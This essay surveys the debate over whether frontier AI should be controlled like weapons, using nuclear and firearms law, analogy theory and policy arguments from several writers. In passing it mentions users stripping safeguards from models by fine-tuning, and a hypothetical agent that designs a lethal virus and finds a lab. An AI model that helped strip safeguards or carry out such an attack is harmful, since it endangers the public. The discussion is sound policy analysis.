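# Should AI be controlled like a weapon? What the history of weapons control does and does not show about information technology

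## What public control of weapons means and how AI came to be compared with them

Public control of a technology means that one or more states decide who may make, hold or use it, either by setting rules or by owning the technology themselves. Modern states control weapons this way, though they control hunting rifles far more loosely than nuclear bombs. Since 2023, politicians, scientists and the heads of AI companies have argued over whether the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems should be controlled similarly. Supporters say these systems are, or soon will be, as dangerous as weapons that governments already restrict. Opponents say that AI is software with countless ordinary uses, and that the methods that worked for controlling uranium will fail for software.

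### From the rifle to the bomb

The proposal that a state should control AI "like a weapon" doesn't specify which weapon. Forms of control vary in strictness, and American law, which is permissive about guns and very strict about bombs, has examples of most levels.

On the lowest rung, the state lets people own the thing but punishes forbidden uses and makes owners pay for the harm they do. Ordinary hunting rifles in the United States are close to this rung. A dealer must run a background check on the buyer, but the federal government keeps no general register of such rifles, and the law mostly regulates what owners do with them.

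Licensing is stricter, because private people may have the weapon only with official permission. Small Arms Review explains that the National Firearms Act works this way, requiring registration and advance federal approval for every transfer of the weapons it lists, which include machine guns, short-barrelled rifles and "destructive devices". Ordinary rifles are not listed. Regulations from ATF, the federal firearms bureau, define destructive devices to include bombs, grenades and the larger rockets.

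A tank belongs here too. A number of Americans own one, according to ClearanceJobs, and anyone who can spend more than the price of a luxury sports car can still buy one. The licensing law applies to the working cannon, which counts as a destructive device because of its wide bore. Selling the tank abroad brings in a further level of control, export control, which bars goods, software or knowledge from going to certain foreign buyers without a licence. Export control often serves nonproliferation, the policy of stopping more states or groups from acquiring a dangerous capability, and it can be strict even for things that people at home own freely.

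Nuclear power is an example of inspected private ownership. A company may own a reactor, but the US Code forbids anyone to make, possess or export a nuclear facility without a licence (govinfo). Inspectors then check what the owner does with it. Internationally, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects power plants and research reactors in states without nuclear weapons to make sure that nobody moves nuclear material into a military programme (Afina and Lewis, 2023, *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*).

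There is no licence for an atomic weapon. Another provision of the same code, also on govinfo, makes it unlawful for any person, inside or outside the United States, to develop, manufacture, acquire or possess one, with an exception for the government's own programme. The only level of control above this state monopoly is international ownership, which states have never put into practice for nuclear weapons. The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed to the United Nations in 1946, would have given an international body control of the raw materials and a monopoly of all dangerous nuclear activities, as Hatz recounts in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025).

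Stricter controls also depend more on the nature of the technology. A court can punish misuse if there is evidence of it afterward. Officials can license owners only if they can find them. A government can keep a monopoly only if outsiders cannot make the technology themselves or are caught when they try.

### What there is to control in an AI system

A current AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers. In training, computers repeatedly adjust these numbers until the model predicts text or other data well. The finished numbers, called the model weights, fit in a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware.

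Compute means the specialised chips and computing time that a developer needs to train and run a model. A frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, takes an enormous amount of it. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) describe dependence on finite physical inputs as the one fortunate similarity between AI and nuclear weapons for anyone hoping to control them.

Many companies keep their models' weights private and let customers use the models over the internet, so the companies can refuse a request or cut off a user. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. A developer who later regrets such a release cannot recall the copies. Klyman and Piliero point out that users can also cheaply remove the developer's safeguards by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on data they choose.

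A building full of chips, which a satellite can see, produces a file that may fit on a thumb drive. Much of the disagreement about whether governments can control AI arises because some writers have the building in mind and others the file.

### How an argument from analogy works

"We control weapons, so we should control AI" is an argument from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form: one thing resembles another in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the other has that feature too, or something like it. If the first thing is the bomb and the second is AI, the further feature might be "the state ought to control it" or "the state is able to control it". Fitting this form does not guarantee that an argument's conclusion is true, and some arguments that fit it are worthless.

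Counting similarities and differences cannot show whether a comparison between AI and weapons is sound. Klyman and Piliero list ten things that nuclear weapons and AI have in common and ten that hold only for AI, but the equal totals don't settle the question. The encyclopedia explains why counting fails with an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do so, because the shared logical rules have nothing to do with flocking.

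The shared features must be relevant to the conclusion. Mary Hesse, who wrote about analogies in science, proposed two conditions that make this more precise. The shared features must be causally connected, in the original case, to the feature one wants to carry over, and the new case must not be known to lack anything essential to that connection. The encyclopedia calls the causal condition too strict in general, because it would rule out good analogies in mathematics. The condition seems about right for policy, if "connected" includes the link between a rule and its justification.

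With weapons there are two such links, and different features of the bomb stand at the end of each. States keep the bomb out of private hands because a single device can destroy a city and no private use could make up for that risk. Insofar as the controls have worked, they have worked because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce and leave measurable traces that inspectors can find. That gives two questions to put to AI:

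- The reason: does AI share the feature that justified controlling the weapon?
- The means: does AI share the feature that made the control work?

There can be good reason to control a technology but no practical way to do it, or a practical way but no reason. If a chemist discovered how to make a nerve agent from table salt and vinegar, the reason for banning chemical weapons would apply in full, but monitoring sales of the ingredients would be hopeless because every kitchen has them. The giant mirrors in astronomical telescopes would be easy to control, because few firms can make them, they take years to finish, and an inspector could count every one in the world, but there is no reason to control them.

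Separating the reason for control from the means makes Klyman and Piliero's table more useful. "Pose catastrophic risks", from the list of similarities, bears on the reason, while "decentralized" and "often openly available", from the differences, bear on the means. That AI can resemble human intelligence has no obvious bearing on either. "General purpose" bears on both, because when a technology is useful nearly everywhere, strict control sacrifices more benefits and inspectors have more trouble picking out dangerous uses. The reason and the means are connected, since it is hard to justify a burdensome control that barely works. But they need separate evidence, because a technology can be dangerous even if its code leaks and inspectors cannot contain it.

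### How the comparison spread

By 2015, scholars were studying nuclear history for lessons about AI. The comparison reached the wider public in May 2023, when leading AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By the end of June, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had proposed an international agency for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an idea known as an "IAEA for AI". Afina and Lewis immediately objected that there was at the time no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, and that general-purpose software would be difficult, if not impossible, to contain.

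Others drew a different lesson from the same history. In 2024 a US congressional commission on economic and security relations with China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons 2026) reports that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, spoke of "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. A Department of Energy post, quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, declared that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN". The Manhattan Project was also a form of public control, near the top of the ladder, but its purpose was to get the weapon first. People who invoke nuclear history may therefore want the state either to slow AI down or to speed it up.

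In 2026 the argument widened from the bomb to weapons in general. In March, during a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War, the economist Noah Smith published *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* on Noahpinion, and the analyst Ben Thompson, quoted in Gruber (2026), compared Anthropic to a private firm that had built nuclear weapons and then tried to dictate terms to the military. In September a diplomat running for UN secretary-general called for states to regulate AI as they do nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026) and warned that AI would be used in a third world war (Lrytas, *Kandidatė į JT vadoves*, 2026). Gibbons, writing the same month, called the comparison "now ubiquitous" in government rhetoric, policy debates and the media, and thought that parts of it were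 misdirecting policy. By November the governor of Illinois, JB Pritzker, was describing AI as a danger on the level of nuclear weapons. Rinaldi (2026), in *Cosa possono insegnarci le armi nucleari sulla regolamentazione dell'IA*, replied that nonproliferation is a doubtful model because it never removed the prospect of nuclear war. Unlike most of the other objections, this one questions how well control worked on nuclear weapons rather than anything about AI.

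### Rival comparisons, and what the nuclear one is good for

Nuclear weapons are one of many things AI has been compared to. In 2023 the legal scholar Matthijs Maas catalogued 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, sorting them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for or what side effects it has. Each analogy draws policymakers' attention to different issues. Comparing AI to a weapon in civilian hands raises concerns about its spread, how to trace it and terrorism, while comparing it to nuclear weapons as a strategic asset draws attention to rivalry between states. The comparison with electricity highlights its use across every industry, and who gains and loses by it. Maas does not say which analogy is best. He thinks a metaphor can be more or less suitable for a purpose but hardly "wrong", and that the danger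 is forgetting that one chose it.

The choice of metaphor can influence people's opinions. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which participants who read a description of crime as a "beast" leaned towards law-and-order measures, while those who read about a "virus" put more emphasis on public-health-style measures. A majority of the "virus" group still preferred law and order, so the metaphor shifted opinion without determining it. However, the experiment concerned a familiar problem, and people may rely more on a metaphor when they know little about the subject. Research on AI metaphors in particular has since grown fast, with dozens of papers by late 2025, according to Making Science Public (2025).

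Hatz's survey of the nuclear comparison is the fullest. It covers 43 English-language articles and reports that are mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz ran keyword searches of two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the open web, screened the results by title, abstract and introduction, and followed up reference lists. The survey excludes works that discuss the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, make no recommendations, or only seek to extend existing treaties to particular uses of AI, such as AI-enabled weapons.

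Works that compare AI with nuclear technology fall into four problem areas. Some draw on the first years of nuclear technology. The philosopher Toby Ord, for instance, looks at how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and infers that a secretive AI project would also have rivals close behind it and little time for safety work at the end. Others deal with strategy between states. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power refrains from a bid for dominance because its rivals could sabotage its AI infrastructure. A large group discusses international institutions and agreements, especially the IAEA, and most analyses of that agency focus on its limits as a model. The rest concern domestic safety regulation and borrow from the rules for nuclear power plants, such as the principle that an operator must show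 in advance that certain risks stay below a set threshold. Hatz finds this last group quite optimistic.

Critics of the comparison usually point out that AI is general-purpose, digital and hard to detect, that private firms lead its development, that it changes quickly, and that experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz accepts these differences but denies that they make the comparison useless, because the 43 works mostly use it for purposes other than copying institutions. It provides concepts, such as deterrence and stability, for describing exactly how AI rivalry differs from the Cold War. It also provides warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as a bid to lock in American dominance, and a plan that locked in one country's lead in AI could be rejected for the same reason. The comparison is a source of policy ideas too, since international ownership of AI sounds less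 outlandish given that governments seriously discussed something similar in 1946. None of these uses requires as close a resemblance as copying an inspectorate would, and some warnings may even depend on a difference between the two cases.

Hatz's sample favours writers who found the comparison worth using, because Hatz left out anyone who dismissed it without working through a nuclear case or without recommending an alternative. The review is therefore poor evidence of how experts in general regard the analogy. Its main finding still holds, because a few sound examples are enough to show that one can learn from nuclear history without copying nuclear institutions.

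## The case for treating the strongest AI as a weapon

People who want the state to control AI like a weapon usually fear that an AI company will grow too powerful for its own government to overrule, or that AI will let any angry user do as much damage as an army. Many writers have both fears and treat them as one, but the two rest on different premises and call for different controls.

### A company that could defy the state

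The argument from power goes like this:

1. A state can make laws, defend its people and keep order only if no private body inside its borders can defeat or defy it by force.
2. Frontier AI may come to rival armed force.
3. A company with the final say over such AI would then hold a force that the state does not command.
4. So no state can leave AI of that kind in independent private hands.

Ben Thompson made a version of this case in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* in March 2026, while Anthropic was refusing to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. He starts from a January remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that selling advanced AI chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", and asks what would follow if the comparison were literally true. Nuclear weapons limit what other states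 can do to their owner, which is why the United States could bomb Iran around the time he wrote but could not bomb North Korea. Thompson argues that a company with something equally powerful would be gaining the means to defy its own government, and that the government would have every incentive to destroy the company.

Thompson's argument is conditional. He grants that current models obviously do not rival the US military. But if they are heading that way, as Amodei insists, Thompson argues that Anthropic must either accept a subservient position or expect the government to destroy the company or remove Amodei.

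Amodei was talking about exports, not domestic ownership of AI, but it is hard to accept the comparison for one and reject it for the other. If the reason to keep chips from China is that they confer military power on the scale of the bomb, a government also has reason to care who holds that power in San Francisco. A friendly company is less alarming than a hostile dictatorship, but its good intentions don't settle Thompson's question of whether the state could overrule it.

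In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, the investor Erik Torenberg (2026) illustrates the conditional with a story set in mid-1945. President Truman faces an invasion of Japan that may cause millions of casualties. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who in the story heads a private company that has just tested an atomic bomb, telephones him. The company will supply bombs only with a switch that disarms them over any population centre, and it will keep its own arsenal, with switches that it can turn off. Torenberg admits that it isn't obvious what Truman should do. The story still works, because the company's veto seems strange even to a reader who wishes nobody had bombed Hiroshima.

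Noah Smith argues on Noahpinion that if a private militia could beat the army, the government could no longer make laws, keep the public safe or carry out the will of the voters. Smith sets a lower threshold than Thompson does for ruling out private ownership of a weapon. The owner of one nuclear bomb could not defeat the US armed forces, but Smith thinks private ownership is unacceptable because the armed forces could not stop the owner from destroying a city. Smith also argues that competition between AI companies would not help, because several companies with godlike AI would make their chief executives warlords instead of making one of them emperor of the Earth. Smith, who considers Amodei a personal friend, advises Amodei's company to submit to the government.

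Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had reached a similar conclusion in 2024. *IV. The Project*, part of his *Situational Awareness*, predicts that the US government will be running some form of AI project by 2027 or 2028, because superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, will probably make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. Aschenbrenner focuses more on the chain of command than on raw power. He argues that courts, constitutions and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained armed forces for centuries, whereas the special boards and charters of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". He also thinks security alone might justify a government project. A private company probably can't stop Chinese spies from stealing its model weights, so leaving superintelligence to start-ups might amount to giving it to China.

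### A weapon in everyone's hands

The argument from misuse starts with individuals:

1. The more harm one person can do with a weapon, the more tightly society restricts who may have it.
2. AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only giving advice, will soon let one person do more harm than a gun or a tank can.
3. Almost anyone can use these agents, without a licence and with few safeguards except those that the companies have added themselves.
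4. So society should restrict the strongest agents at least as tightly as it restricts weapons that do comparable harm.

Smith makes this case in the second half of his Noahpinion essay. His scale runs from guns to tanks to nuclear bombs. He mistakenly thinks the law bans tanks with a working main gun, when it only requires a license for them. The error doesn't weaken his argument, because AI could be licensed too.

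Smith draws on Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which argues that mass destruction requires both motive and ability, and that until now only a small number of highly trained people have had the ability. A disturbed loner can attack a school but probably cannot release a plague. Amodei worries that AI will teach the loner how. Smith thinks this understates the danger, because an AI agent might do the work itself. He imagines a teenager called Eric who, furious at a romantic rejection, strips the safeguards from a coding agent, has it design a lethal virus and tells it to find a laboratory that will post him a sample. Other agents might crash cars, turn industrial robots on people or send military units false reports of an attack. Smith expects that someone will eventually do something like this and that governments will act only afterwards, much as few people thought of airliners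 as weapons until September 2001.

Smith also raises cars as a counterexample. A driver can commit mass murder by steering into a crowd, yet the public may own cars because controlling them like guns would devastate the economy. AI agents promise huge economic gains too. Smith doesn't really answer this objection, and says only that agents are more likely unregulated because nobody has yet used one as a weapon.

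But countries accept the harm cars do in exchange for their convenience because one car can do only so much damage. No country would let every adult own a car that could kill a million people, however convenient it was. Governments also control cars through driving tests, number plates and compulsory insurance, without asking anyone to justify wanting one. The example is therefore an argument against banning AI agents or reserving them for the state, but not against licensing them.

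Governments may also impose controls for more ordinary reasons than fear of mass killing. One of Smith's readers pointed out that hobbyists' model aircraft led to the drones that now destroy oil refineries. Smith replied that governments had regulated drones almost from the start, probably because they were a nuisance and a threat to privacy.

### Different fears, different controls

On the left, the journalist Spencer Ackerman has called for the government to seize the AI companies, describing AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs (*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, October 2026). He cites a senior Anthropic researcher who had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He also cites a bill that Anthropic was promoting, under which regulators would block a model's release if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50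 people or to cause a billion dollars of damage. Ackerman reads this as permission to kill up to 50 people. That is unfair, since homicide law would still apply below the threshold, but by promoting the bill a leading company did accept that some models would be too dangerous to sell.

Readers took the column for a proposal to bail the companies out, much as France had paid heavily for the firms it nationalised in the 1980s. Ackerman (2026) replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should get nothing. Ackerman described control of such a weapon as "a sovereignty question" and argued that the state could take the weapon under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence.

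Ackerman wonders whether the companies are building an extinction machine, committing fraud or both. If the extinction forecasts are sales talk, the comparison to a weapon of mass destruction fails, and the argument has to rest on the companies' dishonesty and the threat to white-collar jobs. Those might be good reasons for public ownership, but they are not reasons for treating AI like a weapon. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders argues for public ownership without the comparison. He says the public should share the wealth because companies trained AI on the collective knowledge of humanity.

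Other socialists doubt that ownership is the issue. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) also calls AI a weapon, but one that employers use in class war to cheapen labour, and argues that it would do the same under state ownership. Jacobin's *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) objects that elites could still control a publicly owned AI.

So people who agree that AI is a weapon can still disagree widely about what the government should do. Ackerman wants confiscation. Aschenbrenner expects something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the government, the AI labs and the cloud companies. He notes in Situational Awareness that private firms make components for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one, and that his plan would therefore give private firms a larger role than is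 usual for such weapons. Thompson wants Anthropic to leave decisions about military use to Congress and the president, and wants Congress to pass new laws against AI surveillance.

Thompson even opposes the kind of restriction that Smith's argument about misuse seems to require. If only closed models existed, he writes on Stratechery, their owners would have unimaginable power. He also thinks that the best defence against AI will be more AI, and concludes that open models are safer. Concerns about power and misuse conflict because spreading the strongest AI widely enough that no company can dominate puts it within Eric's reach, while keeping it from him leaves it with fewer holders. A state monopoly appeals partly because it would deal with both problems, but it would do so only if the state could be trusted with the technology.

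### How close AI is to the threshold

Both arguments depend on some AI system being dangerous enough to treat as a weapon, or soon becoming so. Thompson concedes that no company could yet rival the military, and the events of 2026 support him. In June, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, which the company could do only by disabling them for everyone. A nuclear-armed state such as North Korea would have refused an order to give up its warheads because it can retaliate, but a company's models run in data centres that the police can enter.

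The best defence of the argument is that a state must act while it still can. If AI ever enabled a company to resist the state, an order from the Commerce Department would come too late. That is a good reason to prepare early, but it makes the case depend on forecasts, especially the forecast that somebody will get far enough ahead.

Dwarkesh Patel doubts this in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, a March 2026 essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast that answers both Thompson and Aschenbrenner. Patel concedes that if a single entity could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and might take over the world with them, it should not be a private company. But he expects many competing suppliers, so if one refuses to serve the military, the government can sign a contract with another. This is a strong reply to Torenberg's story, in which Truman has only one supplier of atomic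 bombs. If half a dozen firms had been selling them, Truman could have bought them elsewhere.

It is a weaker reply to Smith, who already allows for several companies and thinks they would all be warlords. Competition gives the government access to AI, but it doesn't guarantee that the government can overrule the companies. The government could do that only if its own AI were about as good as theirs, or if the data centres stayed within reach of the police.

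The threshold for misuse is lower, and some systems may be nearer to it. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities, and offered it only to selected partners. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a company that does this has conceded "the central premise behind state control", that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. The company has at least conceded a premise of licensing, but restricting access doesn't imply a power that rivals the army's, since pharmacists also keep some drugs behind the counter.

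Eric's virus is further off. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that AI may remove some information barriers, but an attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill that can't be learned from reading. Eric has none of these, and a laboratory would have to supply them all without asking questions. But he may be the wrong person to worry about. AI Frontiers' *We're Failing to Evaluate How Biologists Could Misuse AI* (2026) points out that most studies of biological risk test whether AI helps novices, and that experts with AI could be far more dangerous. There are fewer experts than angry teenagers, and presumably very few want to start a plague, but those few already have the equipment and the skill.

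### How much of AI the state would have to control

Even if some systems cross the threshold, it doesn't follow that the state should control AI as a whole. American law restricts hunting rifles less than nuclear bombs, though both are weapons. If access should depend on how much harm a thing can do, as on Smith's scale, then a model that drafts letters should be restricted less than one that designs viruses, and most AI would belong at the bottom of the scale.

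Aschenbrenner accepts this. The government kept nuclear weapons for itself but let private companies run nuclear power stations, and Boeing used what it learned from building bombers to make the 707 airliner. Situational Awareness expects civilian uses of superintelligence to develop in the same way once the first dangerous period has passed. The difficulty is that an airliner and a bomber are separate machines, while a single AI model may do both civilian and military work, depending on what its user asks for.

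On the technology talk show TBPN, Thompson discussed his article and raised a further difficulty, which is how to pay for the models. Robert Noyce, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, decided in its early days to sell chips to the government but not to design chips for it. Government orders were reliable but small, and designing chips cost so much that it made sense only for the largest possible market. Thompson thinks this applies even more to AI, where spending on data centres is approaching a trillion dollars a year and government contracts come to single-digit billions. The atomic bomb began as a government project with one customer, whereas AI companies can afford to build frontier models only because they sell them to everybody. A state that kept the best models to itself would therefore lose the revenue that pays for them. Aschenbrenner answers that Congress will find trillions of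 dollars, which is possible, but Congress would have to keep providing the money.

Patel, who compares AI with industrialisation, would ban particular destructive uses instead. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather block the later steps of an attack than restrict the model. For biology, their Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials, and paying trusted experts to look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI, and they keep working when somebody publishes a similar model a few months later.

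This is the best reply to the argument from misuse, but it depends on a government doing a great deal of unglamorous work, and the two authors admit that Washington has a poor record of doing it. The reply also works best where an attack needs something physical. Screening DNA orders is itself a form of weapons control, applied to an ingredient of the virus rather than to the software. An attack made entirely of code has no ingredient to screen, so defending against it means repairing the systems it would hit.

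There are also lighter ways to control the companies themselves. Another article in AI Frontiers proposes giving the government the right to pause AI, along with powers of taxation, and argues that nationalisation would do more harm than good. A right to pause would answer much of the argument from power, because the state needs the final say and can have it without owning the companies.

### What states will do and what they should do

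Thompson and Aschenbrenner both say they are making predictions. Aschenbrenner writes in Situational Awareness that his "main claim is not normative, but descriptive". Thompson told TBPN that he wished he had put the same caveat in his article, and that by "intolerable" he had meant intolerable to those with power, not to himself.

The broadcaster Rob Wiblin (2026) objects that Thompson's article nevertheless slips from describing how the powerful behave to saying how everyone else ought to react. The objection is fair, because an article that only predicted a government's behaviour would not need to call a company's resistance "fundamentally misaligned with reality". A mugger has no right to someone's wallet, even if it might be prudent to give in to him and foolish to be surprised by him.

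Wiblin also questions whether the dispute with Anthropic bears out the prediction. A government that had just realised that companies were building something like private nuclear weapons would presumably worry about all of them, try to stop the designs from leaking to China and ask Congress for new powers. Instead, the government punished one company over the terms of a contract and kept dealing with its competitors. Better evidence for the prediction had appeared by June, when politicians were discussing public stakes in AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Karp, the head of the defence software company Palantir, had warned other executives that those who wanted to nationalise had momentum. But a financial stake is very different from Aschenbrenner's secure research site, and many people who want the government to take a stake, like Sanders, are thinking about money.

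Smith comes closest to giving a reason as well as a forecast. He argues that the state's monopoly on force is valuable because it makes possible laws that bind everyone, public safety, and a government that can do what voters ask. Anyone who values those things has a reason to want the state to stay stronger than any company. However, this reason supports only as much control as the state needs to stay stronger, and it is weaker where a government uses its power against those same laws and voters.

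Aschenbrenner argues that if a government project is coming anyway, it should start early, while there is time to secure the laboratories and settle who answers to whom. He also wants the Senate to confirm the project's leaders, because Congress and even the vice-president did not know about the Manhattan Project. This advice is sensible for anyone who is sure of the forecast, but risky for anyone who isn't, because officials who prepare for a government takeover make one more likely.

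## The case that AI is a general technology and should be regulated by use

The arguments from power and from misuse both treat AI as a weapon or something that will soon become one. Critics reply that AI is a general-purpose technology, used throughout the economy like electricity, and that military uses don't make such a technology a weapon. Most of these critics want governments to regulate AI by use. Rules would apply to what people do with AI, such as lending money, diagnosing patients or breaking into computer networks, and nobody would need permission to build or own a model.

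Regulation by use can be strict. American officials set standards for driverless cars and can revoke a company's licence to run them, without having to decide who may own a neural network. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think losing its licence was a big part of the reason Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo.

### The comparison with factories

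In March 2026, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel applied the weapon argument to the Industrial Revolution. Industry eventually led to aerial bombardment, chemical weapons and the atomic bomb, all far beyond the understanding of seventeenth-century Europe. If such consequences give the state the right to control a technology, governments could rightly have seized whatever factories they liked, told the owners how to run them and ruined those who said no. Patel says free societies instead banned or regulated particular weapons and left the rest of industry alone, and he thinks they should treat AI the same way. He would prohibit destructive acts that would be just as unacceptable if a human performed them, such as cyberattacks, and restrict what governments may do with AI, especially in surveillance.

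The history is roughly right, even for wartime. When a strike threatened American steel production during the Korean War, President Truman seized the mills, and less than two months later the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. Congress could have given him that power but never did, even though steel went into practically every tank and shell the army had. If that did not justify taking over the steel industry, it is hard to see why the state should take over the AI industry merely because AI will go into practically every weapon.

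But Patel's examples also support controls on particular products, not just on how people use them. Free societies forbid private citizens to own an atomic bomb or make sarin, even if they never use it. Governments have also regulated ordinary machinery directly. After repeated steamboat explosions in the nineteenth century, Congress eventually sent inspectors to test the boilers, whatever the boats were carrying. The history of industrialisation is evidence against putting a whole technology under state control, but it includes many controls on particular machines and products.

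Patel's other objection to the comparison with the bomb is that a government refused by one AI company can buy from another. He expects the number of suppliers to grow, and thinks that within 12 months practically anybody will be able to train a model as good as today's best.

Measurements of hacking ability suggest that he is right about how fast capabilities spread. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of such measurements, put the gap at six to seven months in October.

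Patel points out that a few companies cannot prevent mass surveillance by refusing to help with it, because some other vendor will be willing. By the same reasoning, their refusal to help with viruses cannot prevent a plague. The availability of other vendors helps a defence ministry that wants another supplier, but it also helps Eric, the angry teenager in Noah Smith's story, who has an AI agent find a laboratory to make him a lethal virus.

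### Drugs, airlines and physics degrees

The defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn put more weight on AI's generality in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and nuclear technology matters most in world politics because of the bomb. AI has uses in nearly every sector, most of them commercial. It also has low barriers to entry, since anyone can download, copy and modify many advanced models. Horowitz and Kahn take seriously the worry that AI might help unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction, although in mid-2025 they thought it uncertain whether the danger was real. But they argue that having more physics PhDs also makes it easier for a country to get such weapons, and nobody regulates advanced degrees like weapons.

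The comparison with PhDs is less reassuring than it sounds, because a doctorate takes years to earn, its holder can refuse to help, and a physicist, unlike an AI model, can't be copied.

Horowitz and Kahn make a better point about what a state gains from each technology. Even one old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, so there is a strong case for stopping a country from getting its first. With AI, as with machine guns or electricity, it matters more how good a country's technology is than whether it has any. Nonproliferation between states therefore has no obvious threshold to enforce, unless, as they allow, superintelligence one day creates one. There may already be a threshold for individual attackers, because once a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, that novice has little use for a better model.

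Horowitz and Kahn would rely on standards bodies and existing regulators. The models they suggest include the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA is a surprising choice for critics of weapons-style control, because no company may sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA has approved it. This is a form of licensing that applies to the product rather than its use, even though medicines are not weapons.

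Adam Thierer objects on historical grounds. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), he observes that every revolution in communications technology eventually brings calls for political control, always on the grounds that the technology is too powerful to leave to the market. American governments controlled broadcasting and telecommunications for much of the last century through public ownership of the airwaves, licences, price rules and limits on who could enter the market. Thierer says these controls created protected monopolies and stagnant markets. He prefers broad-based taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

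Thierer also draws on the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airline routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter chose to help reform it, concluded that the industry had captured the board so thoroughly that only abolition would help consumers, and he helped Congress dismantle it. But Congress kept the Federal Aviation Administration, which still decides whether an aircraft is fit to carry passengers and who may fly it. The reformers wanted airlines to compete on fares without skipping safety inspections. Thierer's history is a good argument against state ownership, his main target, but a much weaker one against safety licensing. Past exaggerated alarms about technologies such as broadcasting should also make people slower to believe the next one, but there was never a risk that broadcasting would help one person kill a million others.

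### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer governments to invest in resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and keep working, rather than pursue nonproliferation. They count export controls on AI, licences to build or distribute powerful models, and bans on open weights as nonproliferation. In their example, a criminal wants to trick an employee into giving away a password. The criminal scans social media for personal details, picks a target, has a model write a persuasive email and then uses the stolen password. None of the individual tasks is malicious in itself, and the model writing the email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor compare making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They would put the main defences at later stages of the attack, in email filters, browser warnings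 and staff training.

They also worry that if thieves steal a model's weights, or training suddenly becomes much cheaper, a country that relied on keeping AI scarce will have little else to protect it. And if scarcity leaves many products dependent on the same few models, one flaw exposes them all. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to adopt AI would be useful however AI develops. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, also recommend adaptation as a complement to controls, which they think become less feasible as the number of developers grows.

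In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan also raise an objection of principle to restrictions on AI companies, which burden firms that make a tool instead of the criminals who misuse it, often before anyone has shown that the harm will happen. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes justified but set a higher bar for it. That seems fair, though many people accept similar burdens on gun dealers and chemical suppliers, who have usually done nothing wrong either.

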